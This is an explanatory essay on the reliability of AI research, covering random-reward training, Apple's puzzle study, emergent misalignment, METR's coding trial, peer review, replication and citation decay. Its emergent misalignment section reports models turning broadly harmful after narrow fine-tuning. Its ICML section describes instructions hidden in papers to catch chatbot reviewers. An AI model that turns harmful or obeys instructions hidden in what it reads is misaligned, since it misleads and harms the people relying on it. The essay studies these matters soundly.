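The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

GRPO's clipping might explain why training on random rewards can improve a model. It limits each token's change to a percentage of its current probability, so tokens that are already likely can gain more. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. Shao and colleagues gave clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their revised preprint in February 2026. But Chen, Li and colleagues had already calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025)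 that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models.

Even OLMo can improve with coin-toss rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), they raised the score of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the "questions" it trained on were random tokens. The large gain depended on an instruction to show the reasoning and put the answer on a line in a set format, so some of it may come from better formatting.

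The cause is still unknown. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis from October 2026, leaves it open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Ordinary reinforcement learning has held up better. In the peer-reviewed paper *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it worked across models and tasks, while many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already good at the task. ICML accepted *Spurious Rewards* for its 2026 conference, about a year after the preprint appeared. Its abstract now includes a warning that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

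### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a preprint from Apple, tested several of them on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less working, although they were well below their output limits. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper.

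One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which require at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present.

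A reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", went viral within days. Its listed authors were "C. Opus" of Anthropic (the model Claude Opus) and Alex Lawsen of the funder Open Philanthropy. The reply's two main objections were that the models had run out of room to write their answers and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

Lawsen had meant his reply to the Apple reasoning paper as a joke. It was full of errors, as The Decoder reported, and Marcus pointed readers to several mathematical ones in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen realised his mistake when a researcher explained that they regularly had to review conference submissions of about this quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The trade site RCR Wireless had to correct its article, *Anthropic fires back*, after attributing the reply to Anthropic.

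The objection about River Crossing was nevertheless correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs, and Apple also tested models on versions with more pairs. Because no model could have solved those versions, failing them was not evidence of poor reasoning.

The objection that the models ran out of room is right only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The models could write about 64,000 tokens. A 13-disk puzzle takes 8,191 moves, which leaves fewer than eight tokens per move, and Apple asked for the complete list of moves in both the working and the answer. At eight disks, where the models were already failing, they had about 250 tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 moves, long before space ran out.

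Apple revised the preprint and added answers to its critics. It dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. River Crossing has no solution at that size, though Apple explains the change by saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably". Apple also made one sentence more cautious. On 13 June, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) quoted the paper as finding that accuracy ended up "collapsing to zero", and the current text has "near-zero".

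In July, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) published a proper replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They used Apple's prompts with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each puzzle size ten times. To avoid the output length limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

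This also weakens Apple's fallback argument. Shojaee and colleagues defended their River Crossing result by noting that models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so only some reasoning models fail at that size.

The Hanoi failures are real, but "collapse" may be a misleading word for them, because a steep drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that reasoning breaks down at a threshold. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, whatever the size of the puzzle. It then completes all 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, 127 moves 28% of the time and 255 moves 8% of the time. Apple's data don't fit a constant error rate exactly, because Claude sometimes failed earlier on larger puzzles.

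### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work about a year later.

Other groups have reproduced the effect many times. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and ways of fine-tuning, and cites two papers from 2025 for this. Even a "rank-1 adapter" is enough. It leaves a matrix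 of weights $W$ as it was and adds only the product of one column and one row of numbers:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer, and count answers below some threshold as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the threshold moves. A high rate can also mean that fine-tuning has made the model worse at answering rather than harmful. The rate depends on the questions too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the misalignment broad but uneven across questions. A figure such as 40.7% therefore applies to a particular model, judge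 and list of questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) is the most critical replication. It also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied, because minor properties of the training data changed it a lot. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. With the lengths matched, the researchers could again push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

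This result reproduces the basic observation of Betley and colleagues, but it gives reason to doubt that a quick fix would be reliable. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

### METR's trial of coding tools

In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, released a preprint of a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

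The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have believed they finished in 48 minutes when they took 71. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found this contrast surprising.

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 40%, according to Domenic, a participant who worked on the JavaScript project jsdom. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI slowed developers down than that it slowed them by 19%. It also covered only experienced developers working on code they knew well, from February to June 2025. The paper's title includes both "Early-2025 AI" and "Experienced Open-Source Developer", but reports of the result often left these conditions out.

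In August 2025, METR tried to update the result with a new experiment that had more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Suppose that ten developers save 30% of their time with AI and ten save nothing, so the true average is 15%. If half of the first group drop out, the measured average among the remaining 15 is only 10%.

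METR therefore thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the new data, found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. The same dropouts probably make both figures too low.

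Like the original result, the correction was misreported. Posts soon claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) had to explain in *METR's developer productivity research* that it had not. METR has not withdrawn the 2025 result, and nobody can now repeat the trial under the same conditions because the tools and the developers' habits have changed.

### How the cases came out

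The table separates the Open-RS claim from the general one about reinforcement learning, because they fared differently.

| Headline result | First public | First check | What remains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning makes small models much better at mathematics | Early 2025 | April 2025 | Real gains for some models, often only on older tests | Narrowed |
| Open-RS training adds 10 to 15 points | Early 2025 | April 2025 | No significant gain | Not supported |
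| Random rewards work almost as well as correct ones | Mid-2025 | Within weeks | True for some models and tests, cause unknown | Narrowed |
| Reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles | June 2025 | Within days | Errors in long Hanoi solutions | Narrowed |
| Narrow harmful training spreads to other topics | February 2025 | Later in 2025 | The effect recurs, but its size varies | Confirmed |
| AI makes experienced developers 19% slower | July 2025 | February 2026, by METR | An estimate for early 2025 that nobody has repeated | Narrowed |

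The speed of correction depended mostly on cost. Anyone with a few graphics processors could download Qwen and test it, and anyone with a pencil could work out that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three. Repeating METR's trial would have meant recruiting developers and waiting months, and only METR tried. So the claim that the web corrects itself quickly looks right for cheap checks and doubtful for expensive ones. (Whether referees would have caught the unsolvable puzzles before publication is a separate question.)

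### What would give an error rate

These four cases can't be used to estimate how often AI safety papers are wrong, because they were not chosen at random. They attracted attention because they were surprising, and surprising results are probably wrong more often than dull ones. They were also checked far more than ordinary papers, whose errors may never be found. Even if four randomly chosen papers all held up, the true failure rate could still be as high as 60%.

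Nobody seems to have re-run the experiments in a random sample of AI safety papers from 2025 or 2026. The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues comes closest for language models, but it covers only one kind of training and only well-known, downloadable models.

There is more evidence about software engineering, where researchers have studied whether papers on language models include the information needed to repeat the work. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, searched 640 papers and their accompanying files for warning signs, such as poor documentation or unclear software versions. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that only 89 of 177 papers reported the settings used to generate the model's answers, although the share rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues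 found that changing just one of these settings, the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, could move a score by up to 15 points. Neither software engineering study shows how often results fail to hold up, because a paper can report every setting and still be wrong.

The social sciences have a better way of checking published results that AI safety research could copy. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse published studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies it could assess, but closely matched the original effect size in only 24%. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies and the people did so in 83%. Reanalysis tests whether the data support the paper, which is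 easier than getting the same result from a new experiment.

For AI safety, the sample should come from a complete list of one year's preprints, lab web publications and conference papers. If about 30% of results fail, a random 80 papers would estimate that rate to within about 10 points:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{80}}\approx 0.10$$

A study of whether peer-reviewed papers fail less often would need about 80 reviewed papers and 80 unreviewed ones to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40%.

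They should write down each paper's headline result, and what would count as a success, before running anything. They should then test each result twice, once with the original model and code and once with a different family of models. The coin-toss result would have passed with Qwen and failed with the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tried, and a single verdict would hide that difference. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), researchers repeated each software-engineering study up to 30 times or until they had spent $500, which suggests a workable budget. With that limit per test, testing 160 papers twice would cost at most $160,000 in computing, though the researchers' time would cost more and some training experiments would exceed the limit.

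Papers about private models are the hardest to check, and leaving them out would bias the estimate of how many results hold up. If researchers can test only 40 of 80 papers and 30 of those hold up, the success rate is 75% among the tested papers but could be anywhere from 38% to 88% among all 80. Access to the companies' models would narrow that range much more than a larger sample would.

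## What finds errors: peer review, invited comments and replication

Checking a random sample of papers would show how many results fail, but not which kind of check would have caught the failures. There is more evidence about peer review than about the main alternatives, which are comments from interested colleagues and replication by other groups, because machine-learning conferences have run experiments on their own referees.

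### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, the chairs of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

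| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split that chance would produce | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The chance figure comes from imagining that each committee accepts papers by lottery. If both accept a share $p$, they split on a share $2p(1-p)$. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, which gives

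$$2\times 0.227\times 0.773\approx 0.351$$

The committees therefore disagreed about a third less often than they would have if they had chosen papers at random. The 2021 figure of 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, compared with 38.7% expected by chance.

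Journals in other fields may be no more consistent. *Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) cites a 1982 study in which Peters and Ceci took 12 published psychology articles and resubmitted them under invented affiliations to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, mostly for serious methodological flaws. The less impressive affiliations may have contributed to the rejections.

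When two committees disagree about a paper, the reason is usually something other than a missed error. Referees also judge novelty and importance, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' calibrated scores was personal opinion. When the 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers for fatal flaws even though one committee had accepted them.

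Neither experiment can show how many errors both committees missed. Agreement between the committees also doesn't prove that their decisions were accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that only counted each paper's references would agree and still choose badly.

### Reviewing under load

Reviewers now have much more to read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Reviewers in the main track wrote about five reviews each. ICML expects them to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, where machine-learning authors tend to put experimental details.

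Invented references are among the easiest errors to check, since anyone can search for the title. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them, even though three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the references as complete inventions, while most of the others mixed real and false details. One reference credited "Nanda, N." with a 2023 article on interpretability that doesn't exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

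A false reference doesn't make a paper's main result wrong, and GPTZero found none in about 99% of the NeurIPS papers. But the ones it found suggest that reviewers seldom look references up, so a newcomer should open a paper before citing it from someone else's reference list.

Some reviewers also have chatbots write their reviews. At ICLR 2026, detection software labelled 21% of reviews (15,899 of 75,800) as AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Those reviews tend to resemble one another, so three of them are less useful than three independent reviews. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that they also give higher scores on average (4.43, compared with 4.13 for reviews by people) and praise and criticise different things.

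ICML 2026 let some reviewers use AI for limited purposes and banned others from using it. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any chatbot to include two specific phrases in its review. They caught 398 reviewers who had papers of their own at the conference and rejected 497 of those papers, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). The trap only catches reviewers who upload the paper to a chatbot and leave the phrases in the review. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. A detector classified only about half of the reviews under the ban as written by people, although such software often flags reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished.

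Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some papers to the two policies. The ban made almost no difference to decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under it and 26.5% under the looser policy. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't harm reviewing, because many reviewers under the ban also used AI, and nobody counted the errors that either group found.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure error detection by inserting an error into a paper and seeing who notices it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The experiment used too few flaws to show much about how well reviewers catch the errors they usually face. Nihar Shah, one of Kim's co-authors, has also compared reviewers with GPT-4. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) reports that the model found the most obvious flaws every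 time, but found a subtler one only when Shah's prompt directed it to that part of the paper.

Newer models do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing a statement and others by deleting one. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about $0.30 a paper, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged the omissions, though a careful psychologist probably would. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many of the others were right, so the test doesn't show how much time an author would waste on false alarms.

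*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models judge machine-learning experiments, a skill closer to what an AI safety referee needs. The researchers paired each design from a published paper with a copy containing one added flaw, typically made by changing about 2% of the text. The best models picked the sounder version in both orders of presentation 78 to 79% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Their true ability may be higher, because the researchers had removed pairs that other models found easy and estimated that 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. A common mistake was to prefer the flawed version because it sounded more specific or followed standard practice, and human referees may well do the same.

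Some conferences already use AI reviews. Every main-track submission to AAAI 2026 received one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

Reviewers, human or AI, can only judge what the authors give them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers that AI systems had produced, some with hidden flaws in their methods. Judgements based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing on a balanced set. Access to other files from the research process raised this to 81.5%. A referee can't find a bug in code they haven't received, though flaws in papers by people may be easier to spot from the manuscript.

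### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda replicated *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and described the work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, the long version of his public comment on the paper. He trained SAEs on a different one-layer model that anyone can download, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. The main result held up, and six of the first eight ordinary features he examined seemed interpretable.

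But about 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. The decoder weights of these rare features pointed in many different directions, while their encoder weights, which detect a feature, nearly all pointed the same way. A second SAE with a different random start found the same direction, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something real in the language model, but he couldn't work out what. When he trained an SAE that couldn't use that direction, its rare features lined up along another one.

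A reader suggested in the comments that these features were slowly dying, and that training was turning them all towards the direction that would activate them least. In February 2024, Anthropic credited Nanda's finding and offered a more detailed explanation. It starts from the input to a feature's ReLU, $w\cdot(x-b_d)+b_e$, which must be above zero for the feature to be active.

Some of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all texts. For those neurons, $x-b_d$ is almost the same on every token, so their part of the sum acts as an extra constant beside $b_e$. For example, if such a neuron's input is always −0.3, a weight of 2 lowers the sum by 0.6 on every token. If a feature hasn't learned a useful direction, training pushes it towards inactivity by making both constants more negative and shrinking its other weights towards zero. The failed features all end up with their large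 weights on the same few neurons, with the same signs, so they point the same way.

Nanda's guess was half right. The direction does depend on the language model, but the features result from the sparsity penalty. A referee could have asked about rare features, since Anthropic's paper mentioned them, but finding their shared direction required looking at an SAE's weights. Replications can also have bugs. Nanda disclosed that he had failed to keep the decoder directions at length 1, which may have affected his other results.

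Few papers attract a commenter willing to put in that much effort. Lorig wants open comments to replace journals, but cites a study in which only about 7% of the 2020 preprints on two biology and medicine servers received any comments over roughly seven months. Papers by famous authors also tend to get more readers and more comments. Junior researchers may hesitate to sign criticism of senior ones, so Lorig would let critics use verified pseudonyms.

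### Attribution graphs on open models

Anthropic's best-known results from attribution graphs concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. In May 2025, two months after publishing those results, the company released code for making the graphs on downloadable models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). On 6 August, Lin (2025) announced a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Neuronpedia hosts the report and lets people make graphs in a browser. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the date of the announcement.

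Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write in the report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviour of small models was often less exciting. When Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas activate first, then features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire chose a harder test, a mechanism that earlier researchers had already described. This mechanism lets GPT-2 continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Circuit tracing found sensible features, but they gave a somewhat different picture from the earlier research. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task.

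The joint report also describes problems the teams found particularly notable. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs for addition show lookup tables instead, so they may reproduce a model's answers without showing how it organises numbers. In many other cases, the graph leaves too much of the computation unexplained for anyone to trace the important steps.

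This was only partly an independent check, because Anthropic researchers helped write the report. But EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own software, so they would probably have found a serious bug in Anthropic's code. Storage was also a problem, because the activations from every layer of a small Llama model for a billion tokens take up over 130 terabytes, although the teams found ways to avoid storing them all at once. Similar collaborations continued, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists new ones with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026.

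This work showed that the method gives reasonable results on other models, which makes the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes more believable but does not confirm it.

### A conference track for refutations

Even a good critique may have few readers. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper or force its authors to withdraw it. They give the example of an early paper on training with human feedback, published by OpenAI in 2020. It included a formula for how far a model's answers move from their usual distribution when it writes several and keeps the best. Later researchers showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether this changes the results of the studies that used it.

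"Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track" proposes that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open such a track. Referees would judge whether a critique is correct and important, the criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The paper argues that main-track reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper or connected to its authors.

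A critique can itself be wrong. One group reported that a defence against manipulated images was not robust, then discovered errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues say the track would therefore need strict review and possibly several rounds of discussion. This would take up the time of qualified reviewers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues already consider too few, although there would be far fewer critiques than ordinary papers. The track would also cover only conference papers, which would exclude most articles on company websites. It would mainly help by making corrections visible and giving researchers credit for writing them, rather than by finding errors that nobody was looking for.

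### What each check can see

| Check | What the checker usually sees | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The text, sometimes code and data | Mostly unpaid reviewers, and authors who wait |
| AI review | The text and any files supplied | Whoever runs it, from under $1 to about $50 a paper in Litvak's test |
| Readers' comments | The text and whatever the authors released | Volunteers, who choose the papers |
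| Replication | Code, data and a model, if they are public | The team that repeats the work |

Outsiders mostly can't do what the last row describes when the research is on a company's private model. They can still check whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers and whether the method works on an open model. They can also test how the company's model behaves, as long as the company still sells access to it. For example, any customer could have discovered how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a spelled-out "bomb", but only Anthropic could trace the computation behind the refusal.

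Companies could let other researchers check more of this work without releasing a model by publishing the recorded activations behind a paper's main figures. Researchers could then redo the analysis, but they still couldn't tell whether the company had tried many other prompts and left out the ones that didn't work.

### A trial of the checks

To compare the checks, researchers could apply all of them to the same papers. They would need about 80 finished but unpublished AI safety papers, with code and data, whose authors agreed to take part. They would plant two errors in each of 60 papers and leave the other 20 unchanged. Litvak worried most that artificial errors may not resemble real ones, so the planted errors should copy mistakes that researchers have made, such as a starting score measured too low, a puzzle with no solution or a bug that marks every feature as dead. Half of the errors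 should be visible in the text, and half only in the code or data.

Each paper would go separately to three referees, an AI reviewer, a group of invited specialists who comment under their own names, and a team that reruns the main experiment. An independent panel would then judge every objection, including objections to passages where no error was planted, since some of those will be right. With 120 planted errors, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a check that catches 50% of them from one that catches 30%, even if errors in the same paper are somewhat alike.

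Replicators will probably find more errors than referees if they can spend weeks on each paper, so the groups need equal budgets. At $2,000 a paper for each of the three human groups, the trial would cost $480,000 plus the panel's time. That budget limits the trial to fairly small experiments. If referees and commenters catch the same number of errors in the text, the remaining argument for peer review will be that it covers papers nobody volunteers to read.

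A smaller trial should cover private models. For a dozen papers from AI companies, one replication team would get access to the model and another only the public material. If the first team finds many more errors, newcomers should put less trust in results from private models, even when those results have passed peer review.

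## Citing pages that change

When someone finds an error, the authors have to correct a text that others may already have cited. Researchers who publish on the web see it as an advantage that they can do this in minutes. Those who prefer journals worry that a reader who follows the citation a year later will find different words there.

### What a citation has to do

A citation lets readers check a claim against its source. They need the same text the citing author read, and they need to know when it appeared and who is responsible for it. They also need an identifier that still works if the text moves.

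| What the reader needs | Journal article | arXiv preprint | Lab web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text | Stays as published, with corrections in separate notices | Every numbered version stays public | May change, and the old text may disappear |
| A date | Date of publication | Date and time of each version | Usually a date of publication, but not always one for corrections |
| An identifier | DOI | Identifier with a version number | Usually only a web address |
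| A responsible author | Named | Named, but the list may change between versions | Usually named |

Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, tells its members to publish important corrections as separate notices with their own DOIs, rather than alter the published article. Some journals do this even for small mistakes. A *Correction* (2017) to a study of changing web pages, for example, only fixes the affiliation of two authors. The wording under a journal DOI can still change, though, because Crossref recommends the same DOI for the accepted manuscript and the final typeset article.

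On arXiv, versions under the same identifier can be very different. According to *Submission Version Availability*, an author who splits a long paper in two replaces it with one of the shorter papers and posts the other under a new identifier. Someone who keeps trying to prove a famous theorem may post each attempt as a new version, even if nothing remains of the previous one.

A paper's arXiv DOI doesn't identify a specific version, because all the versions share it and it always leads to the newest. An exact citation to an arXiv paper therefore needs the version number. The biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv handle DOIs the same way, although openRxiv's *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025) acknowledges that opinions differ on whether each version should have its own.

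### A correction by a factor of 64

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for training sparse autoencoders gives a range for the random starting weights of the decoder, the part that holds each feature's direction. The page first listed the range as $-1/n$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of activations in the input. Anthropic later corrected it to $-1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

If the weights are spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, their average square is $a^2/3$. A direction made of $n$ such weights therefore has a length of about

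$$\sqrt{n\cdot\frac{a^2}{3}}=a\sqrt{\frac{n}{3}}$$

For $n=4{,}096$, the printed limit was 0.00024 and the correct one is 0.0156, 64 times larger. The directions would have started with a length of about 0.009 instead of 0.58. An ordinary SAE's encoder starts as a rescaled copy of the decoder, so its weights would also have been 64 times too small.

Training might recover from this. The recipe's learning rate is 0.0002, and its optimiser typically changes a weight by up to about that much per step, so a weight could make up the difference in around 80 steps. But many features might never become useful after such a weak start. Someone would have to train SAEs both ways to find out.

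Suppose a group used the wrong range from Anthropic's January 2025 update and wrote only that it had followed the update. A reader who looks up the update today finds the correct range, gets different results and may not realise why. Anthropic added a note that quotes the wrong formula, which gives a careful reader a clue, but the note has no date, so the reader can't tell which formula the group saw. The page doesn't keep the earlier text, and there doesn't seem to be a copy elsewhere, although a web archive may have one.

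### Leaving the old text in place

In March 2024, Anthropic changed its mind about ghost grads, a method for reviving dead features that it had covered in its February update. It left the text of the February section as it was and added a line at the top that its views "have changed", with a pointer to the March update. It did the same for its advice on pruning and on a training setting called beta1. Readers can still check a citation to the February text, and newcomers who find it through a search learn that it is out of date. METR also left its 2025 result on coding tools in place and published its later doubts separately.

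This works only if someone remembers to add the notes. Anthropic set aside the tanh penalty in February and brought it back 11 months later, but the February section on it has no note. A newcomer shouldn't assume that a section without a note is current.

### How many links go bad

The largest study of web links in scholarly articles is now ten years old. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) examined 1,059,742 links to web pages other than scholarly papers, taken from articles published between 1997 and 2012. About 24% of the links were dead when the researchers checked them, and 18% had neither a live page nor an archived copy that reliably showed what the citing author had seen.

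Jones and colleagues could compare 241,091 of the live pages with a reliable archived copy from around the time of the citing article. The text had changed on 76% of these pages. A changed page is worse than a dead link in one respect, because the reader gets no error message and may mistake the new text for what was cited.

The 76% includes small changes. By a looser standard, about 60 to 70% of the links in articles from 2012 still led to much the same text in 2015. Many of the links also went to home pages, which are expected to change. The most common link, cited 6,697 times, was to the home page of the statistics program R. On the other hand, the researchers accepted an archived copy as reliable only if copies from before and after the article's publication matched, which excluded the pages that changed fastest.

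Other studies also found a lot of decay:

- Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, used the same links and found problems in seven out of ten articles that cited web pages.
- *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a study of doctoral theses in which 23% of links were dead and about half led to changed content.
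- The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports on a sample of 27.3 million web addresses of all kinds, going back to 1996. About 65% were dead in 2023.

DOIs can fail too. A researcher writing in Information Today reported that 37% of the DOIs in a sample of articles from 2013 to 2022 were broken, about the same as for ordinary links (36%). The article describes the sample inconsistently, giving a total of 2,500 articles but only 100 for each of the ten years. The figure is therefore too unreliable to cite, but it's a good reason to click on a DOI before adding it to a reference list.

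None of these figures is specific to AI companies' research pages, which are probably more stable than the average cited page. Companies have less reason to change a research article than a home page, and they want people to read their research. But a company can still reorganise its website or be bought.

### How many preprints reach publication

A scholar who cites a preprint may hope to replace it with a reviewed version later. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments to US agencies about AI regulation. Preprints made up 42% of the research citations in those comments. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

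The researchers compare this with a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints, and think the difference is probably because recent preprints have had less time. They also found that 64% of companies' citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

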